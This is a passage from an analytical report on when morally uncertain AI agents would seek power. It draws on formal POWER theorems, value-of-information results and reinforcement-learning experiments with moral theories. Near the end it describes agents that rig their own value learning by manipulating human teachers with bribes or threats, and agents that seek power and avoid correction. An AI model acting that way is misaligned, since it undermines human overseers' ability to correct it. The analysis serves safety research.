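| MEC, no learning | Best value on the averaged reward vector | 0.40 | 0.35 | Settle |
| MEC, full learning on arrival | POWER | 0.40 | 0.60 | Acquire |

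The same credences in the same environment therefore lead to either action. Two of these agents seek power and two do not.

For MEC without learning, we can average the theories' reward vectors before choosing a policy. This gives the same result as averaging each policy's value over the theories, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. The averaged vector has 0.40 at A, 0.35 at B, 0.25 at C and 0 elsewhere. The agent acts as if it were certain of a single theory with those rewards. It settles because the best state it could reach by acquiring is B, which has a lower averaged reward than A.

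The two versions of MEC differ only in when the maximum is taken:

no learning:  max over policies of [ c₁V(r₁) + c₂V(r₂) + c₃V(r₃) ]

full learning:  c₁ max V(r₁) + c₂ max V(r₂) + c₃ max V(r₃)

Here V(rᵢ) is the value of a policy according to Tᵢ. With full learning, the agent can use a different policy for each theory, so the second quantity is never smaller than the first. For Acquire it is larger by 0.25, because the agent would go to C if it learned that T3 was correct. For Settle the two are equal, because the agent has no later choices.

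The match with POWER is exact in this example. If D represents the agent's credences, the waiting state has a POWER of 0.40 and the resource-rich state has a POWER of 0.60, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. In general, the definition of POWER implies that

E[ V\*(s) ] = E[ R(s) ] + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s)

where V\*(s) is the best value attainable from state s. MEC with full learning compares the left-hand side, which includes the reward for being in s. It therefore agrees with POWER whenever the states that the two actions lead to have the same expected reward, as they do here. If the theories gave the waiting state enough value of its own, the agent could have reason to settle even though the resource-rich state had more POWER.

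These matches also show that the theorems about optimality probability apply to My Favourite Option, and that the theorems about POWER apply to MEC with full learning. An agent that follows its favourite theory, or uses MEC without learning, in effect has one reward function. Turner and colleagues point out that their results still hold when there is no uncertainty about the reward function, so they cover both of these agents too. For example, four of the six ways of assigning 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to the three outcomes make Acquire the better choice. The agent in the table has one of the other two assignments.

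### When the likeliest option is not the most powerful

My Favourite Option and MEC with full learning give the same figures in the table because each theory assigns value to only one outcome and all the outcomes are equally far away. The two rules can disagree in cases like the detour that Turner and colleagues describe, where the action leading to more POWER is less likely to be optimal.

In a new example with the same kind of detour, an agent has equal credence in three moral theories. The first gives a value of 1 to outcome X, the second to Y and the third to Z, and each gives 0 to everything else. Going north leads straight to Z, where the agent can either stay or move on to a junction that leads to X and Y. Going north-east leads directly to the junction, from which the agent cannot reach Z. The discount factor is 0.9.

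North-east is the better move under two of the three theories, because it leads to X or Y one step sooner. An agent following My Favourite Option therefore goes north-east, which has a 2/3 chance of being right. But Z has a POWER of about 0.93, compared with 0.67 for the junction. An agent that will learn the correct theory after its first step should go north, with an expected value of about 7.9, compared with 5.4 for north-east. This is because going north-east loses all the value if the third theory is correct, while going north only causes a short delay if either of the others is.

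Turner and colleagues prove that this kind of disagreement can remain even when we count relabellings. An action can lead to more POWER for most distributions without being at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions. So we can't infer anything about an agent that uses My Favourite Option from a theorem about POWER alone, even though both rules favour Acquire in the simpler example.

### The illusion of control

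The 0.60 that My Favourite Option gives to Acquire overstates the agent's chance of reaching the right outcome if it acquires and learns nothing more. The agent will then reach the resource-rich state with the same credences as before and go to B, which is more likely to be right than C. Its chance of reaching the right outcome is therefore only 0.35, less than the 0.40 it would have had by settling. The 0.60 also includes the agent's credence in T3, which favours acquiring only because it makes C available, and the agent would not choose C.

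We can avoid this by applying the rule to whole plans, since Turner and colleagues define optimality probability for visit distributions as well as for actions. The plan that ends at A has an optimality probability of 0.40, and the plans that end at B and C have 0.35 and 0.25, so My Favourite Option picks the plan that ends at A. The 0.60 is the probability that *some* plan beginning with Acquire is right, which is a good guide only for an agent that will be able to tell which one.

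Ecoffet and Lehman encountered the same problem in one of their experiments. They call it the *illusion of control*, a phenomenon known from research on multi-agent systems. In their version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent pushes a large man onto the track. A guard protects the man, so the agent must lie to the guard before pushing. Under utilitarianism, the lie doesn't matter and the push may be the better choice. Under deontology, an ethics of duties, the lie is somewhat bad and the push is much worse. Neither theory gives a reason to lie and then not push.

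An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often did this. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow it. When Ecoffet and Lehman applied it to each theory separately, the utilitarian estimate for lying was calculated as if the agent would then push the man. But at the next step, deontology often had enough weight to prevent the push. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced Q-learning with a method that estimates each theory's values from what the agent will actually do, given the compromise between the theories. The pointless lie then disappeared, apart from rare cases that they attribute to unstable training.

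Like Q-learning in that experiment, POWER is calculated as if each theory had full control of the agent, by averaging the best value achievable under each one. This assumption is harmless if the agent will in fact learn which theory is correct. Otherwise, POWER overestimates how useful the resource-rich state is to the agent. When POWER is calculated using the agent's actual policy, it is 0.35 for the resource-rich state and 0.40 for the waiting state, the same as the figures for MEC without learning.

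### Compromise in reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman also built agents of this kind and ran them in small grid worlds, with no discounting. They noted that MEC is easy to implement if the theories share a scale, because the agent can maximise the credence-weighted sum of the theories' rewards. Much of their work deals with what to do when the theories have no common scale.

One method, *Nash voting*, treats the theories as competing voters. Each has the same budget of votes to use over an episode, and the agent weights the votes by credence. In a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence always prevailed, regardless of how many people were on the track. Nash voting hardly ever chose a middle option that might have been acceptable under both theories. The other method, *variance voting*, divides each theory's preferences by their typical spread across the available actions.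 Its choices depended on the number of people at risk, and it often chose the middle option.

But options that nobody wants can distort variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people, with a value of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose it, but its presence made the agent switch the trolley to the other track less often. The new action greatly increased the spread of utilitarian values, so utilitarianism had less influence over the original choice. This suggests a complication for an agent that gains power, because new options can change how much each theory counts even if the agent never uses them.

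None of these experiments involved moral learning. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents under many different credences so that a designer could later change the credences without retraining, but they left it to future research to build an agent that revises its own. They also did not measure whether their agents sought power. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) later built partly on this work in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, which examines what can go wrong even in the simpler case where an agent makes a single choice between actions and the theories are assumed to share a scale.

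### Scale and fanaticism

Each theory's unit of choiceworthiness is arbitrary. Changing the unit doesn't affect what My Favourite Theory or My Favourite Option recommends, because each theory's optimal policies stay the same. But it can change what MEC recommends, with or without learning, and it also changes POWER. We therefore can't say how much POWER a morally uncertain agent has in a state until we have decided how the theories' units compare.

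Suppose the agent's credences in T1, T2 and T3 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. On the original scale, Settle is worth 0.1. Acquire is worth 0.5 without learning and 0.9 with full learning. If we multiply T1's units by 10, Settle is worth 1.0, while Acquire is still worth at most 0.9. The agent now chooses Settle however much it expects to learn, because of a theory it thinks is 90% likely to be wrong.

The earlier result for MEC without learning is even more fragile. At credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, multiplying T2's units by 1.2 raises the value of Acquire from 0.35 to 0.42, so the agent chooses Acquire.

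Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated this sensitivity with an agent that had to decide whether to divert a trolley from several people towards one. They gave deontology a value of −1 for diverting it, then repeated the experiment with −10. Both numbers represent the same preferences, but they led to different choices. With five people on the track and equal credences, doing nothing has an expected choiceworthiness of −2.5. Diverting the trolley has −1 when deontology's value is −1, so the agent diverts it, but −5.5 when the value is −10, so the agent does nothing. (The figures for five people are a new calculation from their values.) Variance voting gave the same results with both values.

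Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when a theory dominates an agent's decisions even though the agent has very low credence in it. Szabo and colleagues illustrate this with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped in the left room. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism, which assigns −1 to choosing the left room and −2 to choosing the right. It has a credence of 0.01 in a form of deontology, which assigns −10,000 to the left and −1,000 to the right, because leaving someone in plain view to die would violate a very strong duty. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, and its 0.99 credence in utilitarianism does not affect the choice.

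Szabo and colleagues argue that we can't simply treat the difference in such cases as a mistake about units and normalise it away, because on some theories more really is at stake. They cite the absolute prohibition of torture in international law and, on the utilitarian side, the enormous value some people place on the long-term future.

Fanaticism could therefore push an agent towards power or away from it. A small credence that gaining control is a grave wrong could outweigh everything else, but so could a small credence in a vast good that only a powerful agent could achieve. The relabelling theorems are compatible with both, because they don't determine which member of an orbit represents the agent.

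Szabo and colleagues report a proof that MEC is maximally fanatical, and propose two replacements. One discards the most extreme evaluations before averaging. The other ranks actions by their credence-weighted median evaluation, and they say it is not fanatical at all. In the example with T1's units multiplied by 10, an agent with full learning has 0.9 of its credence in theories that give 1 to Acquire and 0 to Settle. Acquire therefore has a median of 1 and Settle a median of 0, however large T1's units are. But a median rule also ignores T1 when the stakes really are that high, so it's unclear whether it is always an improvement.

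### Which rules relabelling can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli's results apply to any retargetable decision rule, meaning one whose choice we can redirect by changing a parameter. For a morally uncertain agent, the natural parameter is the whole distribution D, which we can relabel without changing the credences.

All four ways to decide are retargetable in the choice between Settle and Acquire. For My Favourite Option, the swap turns every theory that favours Settle into one that favours Acquire. The other three follow from a more general argument, which is new here. It covers any rule that scores each plan using only the theories' credences and the values they give the plan, provided the score never falls when one of those values rises. An action's score is the score of the best plan that begins with it. If the agent will learn the correct theory, the action's score is instead based on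 each theory's favourite plan among those that begin with it. The pairing argument from the previous section then works with scores in place of best attainable values, because its inequalities between copies hold for each theory separately and therefore for the combined score.

The median rule is also retargetable, and so is *maximin*, which chooses the action whose worst evaluation by any theory is least bad. Szabo and colleagues consider maximin extremely prone to fanaticism because it ignores credences altogether, but a rule can be retargetable and still be a bad way to make moral decisions.

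Moral prohibitions are the most important test, and the result depends on where we represent them in the model. Suppose T1 prohibits holding too much power and therefore assigns −100 to the resource-rich state. At the original credences and a discount factor of 0.9, an MEC agent would settle even with full learning, because the expected penalty of 36 far exceeds anything it could gain. But because the penalty is part of T1's reward vector, the swap moves the penalty to the waiting state, and the relabelled agent acquires. The rule is still retargetable, and the theorems still hold.

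Now suppose instead that a fixed veto keeps the agent from ever entering the resource-rich state, whatever its theories imply. Swapping the rewards does not affect the veto, so the agent settles under every relabelling. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem therefore does not apply, for the same kind of reason that it does not apply to their rule that always makes the same choice.

An agent that refuses power only because it believes a theory that condemns power has a penalty of the kind in T1. If it lost confidence in the theory, it might stop refusing. An agent with a veto would refuse even if it became certain that gaining power was right.

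## How much depends on expecting to learn which theory is right

Under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), one agent in the previous section should settle and the other should acquire, although they differed only in what they would learn. The figures for Settle and Acquire below, and any derivations without a citation, are original to this report.

### What moral learning is worth

Without learning, an MEC agent can expect the maximum of an average, and with full learning it can expect the average of the maxima. The difference is the value of moral learning:

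value of moral learning = Σ cᵢ max V(rᵢ) − max Σ cᵢ V(rᵢ)

In his thesis, Turner proves that the value of information about reward is never negative. One way to see why is through regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy under a given theory. The value of moral learning is the smallest credence-weighted regret that any single policy can achieve. Regret can't be negative, so this value can't be either. It is zero only if one policy is best under every theory in which the agent has some credence.

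At credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, learning is worth 0.25 at the resource-rich state and nothing at the waiting state. The advantage of Acquire over Settle for an agent that will learn the truth is therefore

(0.35 − 0.40) + (0.25 − 0) = 0.20

Acquire does worse on the best single destination (the first bracket), but its advantage in the value of learning (the second bracket) outweighs this disadvantage.

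An agent that expects to learn nothing can still have reason to gain power. If the resource-rich state also led to a compromise outcome worth 0.5 under every theory, such an agent would acquire resources to reach that outcome, which it could identify in advance, rather than to keep its options open.

### The sealed coin

Yudkowsky and colleagues describe an extreme case in the reference page *Moral uncertainty*. An agent has one of two utility functions, depending on how a fair quantum coin landed. Someone flipped the coin inside a sealed box and then blew up the box. If the agent thinks it can never find out how the coin landed, it will behave from then on as if it were certain of a single utility function, which is the plain average of the two because the coin was fair. They conclude that moral uncertainty must be resolvable by some conceivable observation to function as uncertainty at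 all.

Their contrasting example is an agent for which eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if he didn't. They say this agent will want to look into political history. That seems to require evidence that is obtainable and could also change the agent's choice. If the only alternative to cake is nothing, the agent will eat the cake either way, so the history is no use to it. Suppose it could also have a pie worth €9 in either case, and thinks the two histories equally likely. Without research, cake and pie both have an expected value of €9. With research, the agent can have the cake if it is worth €10 and the pie otherwise, which raises the expected value to €9.50.

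An MEC agent that will never learn whether T1, T2 or T3 is correct is in the same position as the agent with the sealed coin. It may seek power if its averaged rewards favour doing so, but its uncertainty gives it no extra reason to seek power.

### When credences are symmetric

If the agent has no more reason to expect value in one state than in another, its credences are symmetric in the sense of Tarsney's first assumption about random utility functions. This means that relabelling the states in a utility function gives another function that the agent considers equally likely.

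Symmetric credences stay the same when we swap two states, so the two states must have the same expected reward. This holds for every pair, so the expected reward is some constant k in every state. Every policy is therefore worth k/(1 − γ), including going straight to a terminal shutdown state and staying there. An agent with these credences that expects to learn nothing is indifferent to power.

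An agent that expects to learn which theory is right prefers Acquire to Settle. With a credence of 1/3 in each of T1, T2 and T3, both options are worth 1/3 without learning. With full learning, Acquire is worth 2/3 and Settle is still worth 1/3. The symmetry here covers only the three outcomes, which is enough because every theory gives 0 to the intermediate states. More generally, if n equally likely theories each value a different outcome, access to k of those outcomes is worth 1/n without learning and k/n with full learning.

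An observer with symmetric credences about which goal an agent has should expect it to acquire power with probability 2/3. If the agent itself has those credences about which goal is right, and will never find out, the tendency towards power disappears. This difference poses a problem for the simplest argument that the theorems transfer to morally uncertain agents.

A small change in credences ends the indifference, but the resulting preference is weak. If the credence in T2 rises to 0.34 and the others fall to 0.33 each, the agent that learns nothing prefers to acquire by a margin of 0.01. The agent that learns prefers to acquire by a margin of 0.34. A slight drawback or a mild moral objection to acquiring would reverse the first agent's preference but not the second's.

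The closest published result on the side of learning comes from Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They consider an AI assistant that doesn't know what its designer wants. At some random time t the designer reveals the true reward function, and until then the assistant has no way of learning more about it. They compare it to an Uber driver without a passenger, who may head for a place from which many likely customers are quick to reach. With values multiplied by 1 − γ to keep them finite, what the assistant can expect is

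(1 − γ) E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ, γ) ]

where R̄ is the averaged reward. The first term is what the assistant earns by the average standard while it waits. The second depends on how well placed it is, when the news comes, to pursue whatever goal it turns out to have. If R̄ is the same in every state, only the second term matters, and the assistant simply maximises its discounted POWER at the time of the reveal. If the expected time of the reveal recedes to infinity, the assistant can't do better than maximise R̄, as with the sealed coin.

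The proof does not require the reward function to be a designer's, so we can substitute the correct moral theory and combine the result with the relabelling argument, a step the paper does not take. Fully symmetric credences have an orbit with only one member, so what holds for most of the orbit holds for the agent. If the agent will learn the correct theory just after its first move, and state A offers a copy of everything available at state B, then moving to A is at least as good as moving to B by the agent's own credences. This is the best case for applying the theorem to moral uncertainty, and it requires both symmetric credences and learning the correct theory.

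### How likely the learning has to be

Few people expect to be told the moral truth on a known date. Suppose instead that the agent has a chance q of learning the correct theory in time to choose between B and C, and otherwise learns nothing. At credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, Acquire is worth

0.60q + 0.35(1 − q) = 0.35 + 0.25q

Settle is worth 0.40, so Acquire is better only if q is greater than 0.2. When the agent has at least as much credence in T2 as in T3, the general condition is that q exceeds (c₁ − c₂)/c₃.

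| Credences in T1, T2, T3 | Settle | Acquire, no learning | Acquire, full learning | Acquire is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | q is above 0 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 | q is above 0.2 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 | q is above 0.6 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.45 | never |

In the last row, the agent thinks T1 is more likely than the other two theories combined, so no amount of later learning would justify giving up A.

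Moral evidence is probably more like a fallible hint than a small chance of certainty. Suppose that at the resource-rich state the agent hears an argument that supports either T2 or T3. If one of those theories is correct, the argument supports the correct one with probability a. If T1 is correct, the argument is no use. At the original credences, the agent will follow the argument and go to C only if a is above about 0.58. Below that, it goes to B whatever it hears, so the argument is worth nothing. Above it, Acquire is worth 0.60a, which beats Settle only when a exceeds 2/3. An agent could therefore shift its credences a good deal by studying moral philosophy and still have had no reason to choose Acquire.

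Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli also consider an assistant that has the same chance p of learning its goal at every step. It should then act like an ordinary agent with a known goal. Its reward for a state is 1 − p times the averaged reward plus p times the average best value attainable from there, and its discount factor falls from γ to (1 − p)γ. The weight on being able to pursue many goals is therefore proportional to the chance of learning.

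### Good's theorem on free information

Decision theorists had studied the value of information long before anyone proved a power-seeking theorem. The standard result is from I. J. Good in 1967, although Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state it as the claim that a rational agent will make any available, free and relevant observation before choosing an act. In symbols,

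Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h and p) a(h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h) a(h)

Here h ranges over hypotheses, p over the things the agent might observe, and a over acts. Cr is the agent's credence, and a(h) is the value of act a if h is true. On the left, the agent picks the best act for each observation, while on the right it picks one act for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could always ignore what it saw. If the hypotheses are moral theories and the observation reveals the correct one, the left side is the average of the maxima and the right side is the maximum of the average, as in the earlier comparison.

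The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its credences by the usual rule of conditional probability. Looking must not use up money, time or opportunities, or affect whether any of the acts would succeed. The possible observations must exclude one another, so that the agent learns exactly which of them is true. MEC maximises expected utility if the theories share a scale, but the median rule from the previous section does not. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, which shifts credences without establishing anything for sure. This extension matters here because moral arguments are seldom conclusive.

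Ahmed and Salow argue that the conditions are more contentious than they look. One of their counterexamples is a clock with a single hand and 60 unmarked positions. The viewer can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it points to 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, when it is odd. If she can pay 60 cents to bet on either even or odd, and a winning bet returns a dollar, looking will always lead her to buy the losing bet. Her possible observations overlap, which Good's proof does not allow. Their other counterexample concerns people who dislike variable outcomes more than expected utility theory permits, and who may reasonably prefer not to look.

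Someone with blurred moral perception might be in the viewer's position, in which case reflection would predictably lead her away from the truth. It is hard to say how common this is. Ahmed and Salow also defend the safer principle that a rational agent will make its act *depend* on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely, which doesn't require the agent to learn the answer. For instance, you could program a computer to place a bet according to a fact that it can detect and you can't. Similarly, a morally uncertain founder could leave a bequest to trustees who will know more than she does. She would get the value of moral learning without having to learn anything herself or hold the power when it is used.

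### Kreps's theorem on flexibility

Good's theorem compares deciding with and without information when the options are fixed. To analyze power, we also need to compare different sets of options, as Kreps (1979) does in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He considers someone who chooses a set of options now and will pick one item from it later. This person has a preference for flexibility if they always consider a set at least as good as any of its subsets. They may consider the union of two sets strictly better than either, which could never happen if they already knew which item they would want.

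Suppose there are finitely many items and the person can rank all the sets consistently. Kreps needs only two further conditions. The first is that larger sets are never worse than the sets they contain. The second is that if adding some items to a set makes it no better, adding them still makes no difference once the set has grown in other ways. He proves that she then ranks the sets as if each had the value

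value of a set = Σₛ max U(x, s)

where the maximum is over the items x in the set, and s ranges over possible future states of her own tastes. This has the same form as the average of maxima. If each state is a moral theory and U is choiceworthiness multiplied by credence, the set containing B and C is worth 0.60, while B alone is worth 0.35 and C alone 0.25.

The theorem derives a model of the person from her preferences, but it doesn't reveal her credences. Sadowski (2013) explains in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that standard representations of this kind cannot separate beliefs from tastes. For example, a credence of 0.35 in a theory that assigns B a value of 1 would imply the same preferences as a credence of 0.175 in a theory that assigns it 2. Sadowski solves this by letting the person's choice of a set also depend on observable circumstances.

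Neither Good nor Kreps assumes any symmetry between outcomes. If the resource-rich state led to A as well as to B and C, Acquire would be worth 0.40 + 0.60q, so any chance of learning which theory is right would make it better than Settle. The same holds for any credences split between at least two of the three theories. This conclusion is stronger than that of the relabelling theorems because it applies to this agent rather than to a majority.

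This argument only works for comparing a set of options with part of that set. In the original example, neither action offers everything the other does, so the agent can't choose between them based on a preference for flexibility alone. It has to use its actual credences and chance of learning which theory is right, unless the environment and the credences are symmetric enough for the relabelling argument to apply.

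### Whether moral evidence arrives, and who gets it

In the game that Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli describe, somebody knows the true reward function and eventually announces it. Nobody is in that position with moral theories. An agent can expect arguments, new cases to test its intuitions on, and the opinions of thoughtful people, which sometimes change minds. But it may still be unsure once it has all the evidence there is, in which case q stays below 1 however long it waits. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) allows for this in its model of an agent that learns its values.

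Resources could speed up the learning. A wealthy agent can pay for research and spend longer on it, and an agent has to survive to learn anything. Suppose q at the resource-rich state would normally be 0.1, and spending some of the resources on moral inquiry raises it to 0.3. The value of Acquire then rises from 0.375 to 0.425, which is higher than the value of Settle. The theorem about the assistant leaves this out because it assumes that the assistant's actions don't affect when the reveal happens.

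However, the agent may not need power to learn. It can still reach all three outcomes from the starting state. If it could stay there until it knew the correct theory, it would be sure of getting the right outcome, minus any value lost to the delay. If it acquires first, its chance of getting the right outcome is at most 0.60. So the better an agent's prospects of learning which theory is right, the more reason it has to delay any choice that rules out an outcome, including the choice to acquire. The founder of the charity, for example, might do best to keep the bequest in the bank while working out which theory is right.

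Power could also make the learning worse. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent that seeks POWER may stop people from correcting it, or go where they can't easily reach it. Powerful people have a related problem when others stop telling them they are wrong. If acquiring reduced q from 0.3 to 0.1, the agent in the example should settle.

### Agents that steer their own learning

So far, the agent has wanted to learn the truth because knowing it would improve its decisions. Armstrong shows that a badly designed agent may instead want to avoid learning the truth, or to choose what the truth is. His example, taken from a comedy sketch, is an agent evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and can first ask which value is right.

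A naive version judges its future actions by its present credences. If it asks, it expects either to bake a cake, which it now values at 0.5, or to cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes the deaths and counts 1.5. So it doesn't ask. The mistake is to ignore what the answer would show. Once we value each action by what the agent will know when it acts, asking is worth the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. (This last figure is a new calculation from Armstrong's numbers.)

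A more sophisticated version avoids that mistake but makes the same choice. It has worked out that the answer will be "cake", yet its credences stay at 50–50 until it asks. It expects 1 from asking and 1.5 from staying ignorant, so it stays ignorant. Armstrong proposes a condition he calls *conservation of expected ethics*, under which nothing the agent does may change the average credence it expects to end up with in any set of values. An agent that foresaw the answer would then already believe it. The condition must also hold conditional on any fact, because otherwise the agent might avoid hearing, for example, that the moral option is the harder one. An agent that satisfies the condition never avoids free moral information, and seeks it only to decide better. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to design such an agent.

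Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, develop the idea with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Being a banker is worth 10 by the banker's standard, and being a doctor is worth only 1 by the doctor's. If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact. But if the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its values by choosing whom to ask. They call such a process *riggable* and say it isn't really learning. When the parents agree and are equally likely to say either career, the child expects an average of 5.5. In the rigged case it can get 10 by asking its mother, and the extra 4.5 doesn't come from being better informed. They also find that agents with riggable learning will sometimes accept a guaranteed loss by every standard they are learning about in order to push the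 learning toward one result.

This gives an agent a second motive for power, which is easy to confuse with the value of moral learning. Armstrong lists ways for an agent to get the answers it wants, such as asking when people are tired, asking leading questions, and using bribes or threats. Money and influence would help with nearly all of them. Such an agent might seek power over its moral teachers while sincerely reporting that it wanted to find out what was right.

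Armstrong's alternative is an agent indifferent to changes in its values. It maximises its present utility function as if that function would never change, then switches without resistance when told to. Suppose such an agent starts with the averaged rewards of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and will learn the correct theory if it reaches the resource-rich state. It still settles, because it gives no weight now to what it will value later. Learning gives an agent a reason to seek power only if the agent expects to learn and cares in advance about acting on the result.

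### If there is no moral fact to learn

Some philosophers deny that there are any moral facts. An agent might give this view some credence, perhaps as a theory on which nothing matters. This theory assigns 0 to every outcome, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the agent puts half its credence in the theory and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, every value in the example halves and the threshold for q remains 0.2.

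An agent that is sure there are no moral facts may still have something to learn, unlike the agent with the sealed coin, even though no observation could show it which theory is correct. It can be unsure what it would value if it were better informed and had thought things through. Its credence in a theory is then its credence that it would come to endorse that theory, and the formula for the value of learning stays the same. Kreps's theorem gives this some support, because it allows a person to be uncertain about her own future tastes, which don't have to be true.

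The agent does have to respect its later views, though. It might expect ten years of wealth to change its values, and regard that change as corruption. Suppose it thinks that in the resource-rich state it would have an even chance of going to C for reasons it now rejects. By its present credences, Acquire is then worth the average of 0.35 and 0.25, or 0.30, which is less than the 0.35 it would be worth if the agent expected never to change its mind.

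Reflection may also have no single endpoint. Someone's conclusions might depend on which arguments she hears first or whom she discusses them with. If so, she partly chooses her conclusions when she chooses how to reflect, much as a child can influence the answer to a request by choosing which parent to ask.

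## Whether the environment has the required symmetry

An agent's gain from learning which moral theory is correct depends on the options it still has at that point. The relabelling argument applies only if the options that come with power contain a copy of the others, and real choices may not meet this condition as neatly as the choice between Settle and Acquire does. The figures for Settle and Acquire below, and any derivations without a citation, are again original to this report.

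### Options that acquiring keeps

In the simplest case, an agent that acquires power can still do everything it could have done otherwise. Extra options never make the best one worse, so every theory would rank acquiring power at least as high as refraining. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness would rank them the same way, whatever its credences and however much it expected to learn.

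Thorstad introduces the results of Turner and colleagues with the idea that one state offers more options than another if it literally includes all of the other's options. He adds that the same should hold if the inclusion appears only after relabelling. This extension is modest for an observer wondering what an unknown agent will do, but it is large for a morally uncertain agent, because only literal inclusion guarantees that the agent loses nothing according to any of its theories.

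Literal inclusion is rarer than it looks because visit distributions record every state along the way. The two routes in the example pass through different states, so even if the resource-rich state led to A as well as to B and C, the inclusion would hold only for final outcomes. That is enough for T1, T2 and T3, which assign value only to final outcomes. It is not enough for a theory that assigns 1 to A and, because it attaches some value to living without power, 0.1 to the waiting state. Under that theory, at γ = 0.9, Settle is worth 8.19 and Acquire 8.1.

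Earning money seems to keep nearly every option open, since the surplus can always be given away, but earning takes time and some options expire. Alice, who had £20 to spend in the example from MacAskill and colleagues, could invest it and buy more bed nets in ten years, but that would be too late to protect the eight children who need nets now. A theory that counts only how many people she protects would accept the later nets as a replacement, while a theory on which she owes help to those particular children would not.

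### When a copy is enough

The relabelling theorems allow many replacements because they don't require any moral theory to value the swapped states equally. For example, B can replace A even though T1 values only A and T2 values only B. T3 treats A and B as interchangeable only because it values neither.

A copy does give the agent a reason if every theory it takes seriously assigns equal value to the two states in each swapped pair. Each option the agent gives up then has a counterpart that is equally good according to every theory, so the effect is the same as literal inclusion. Suppose a founder could open a clinic in one town now, or build an institution that could later open one in either of two similar towns. An impartial theory might well assign equal value to a clinic in any of the three towns, but a theory that gives her special duties to her birthplace would not if she was born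 in one of them.

Turner and colleagues expect copies to be common because many environments are regular. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run possibilities fall into three matching sets, one for each room. This regularity helps a morally uncertain agent when its theories ignore the differences between the matching states.

A weaker condition allows the swap to turn one theory into another, as long as the agent's credences as a whole stay the same. The example meets this condition if the agent has equal credence in T1 and T2. At credences of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, Acquire ties with Settle if the agent learns nothing, and wins by 0.65 to 0.35 if it will learn the correct theory. Acquiring still loses everything T1 values, but the agent's credence in T2 makes up for it.

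| What acquiring offers | Further condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome that refraining offers | The theories value only final outcomes | Every theory ranks acquiring at least as high |
| A relabelled copy | Every theory values the states in each swapped pair equally | Every theory ranks acquiring at least as high |
| A relabelled copy | The swap leaves the agent's credences unchanged | The agent ranks acquiring at least as high, though some theories may not |
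| A relabelled copy | None | At least as many relabellings favour acquiring as favour refraining |

In the last row, the agent's own preference could go either way.

### Outcomes that power puts out of reach

Some outcomes are available only to an agent that has never taken power. For example, people may speak openly to a colleague because she has never been able to coerce them. If she gains that power and then gives it up, she may not regain their trust.

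Suppose the resource-rich state leads to B, C and a version of A in which nobody trusts the agent any more. T1 assigns this version a value of 0.6 instead of 1. At credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, Settle has an expected value of 0.40. Acquire has an expected value of 0.35 if the agent learns nothing and goes to B, and 0.84 if it will learn which theory is correct. Acquire is therefore better only if the agent's chance of learning the correct theory is above about 0.10. If acquiring had kept the trusted version of A available, any chance above zero would have made it better.

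The relabelling theorems do not account for this loss. They allow the trusted version of A to be replaced by the untrusted version, or by B or C, so the formal case for acquiring looks as strong as it would if trust had not been lost.

Trust could also make more outcomes available than power does. Thorstad cites an argument by Gallow that an AI system might lose options by disempowering humans, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. If trusted agents could take part in a hundred joint projects and powerful ones could do only ten things alone, the joint projects could contain a copy of everything available to the powerful agent. Wealth or control over others would then come with less POWER for most distributions. The theorems take as given whether power in the everyday sense brings more options, so we have to find that out for each environment.

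### Theories about features

Moral theories usually value states of the world for their features rather than assigning each state a separate value. These features include how well off people are, how equal they are, and whether anyone has violated their rights. If a theory's value for a state is a weighted sum of the state's features, the relevant relabellings swap the weights.

Turner has studied this case for goals in general. In one of his small grid worlds, going left leads to a triangle and going right leads to a choice between a circle and a star. If rewards can depend only on the shape an agent is standing on, at least two-thirds of the permutations of any set of weights on the shapes make going right optimal. If every square can have its own reward, the theorems guarantee only that at least half of the permutations do. Making rewards depend on features can also weaken the tendency.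 If the only features were survival and death, the ratio in favour of survival would be one to one, even if it were a thousand to one or more when each state could have its own reward.

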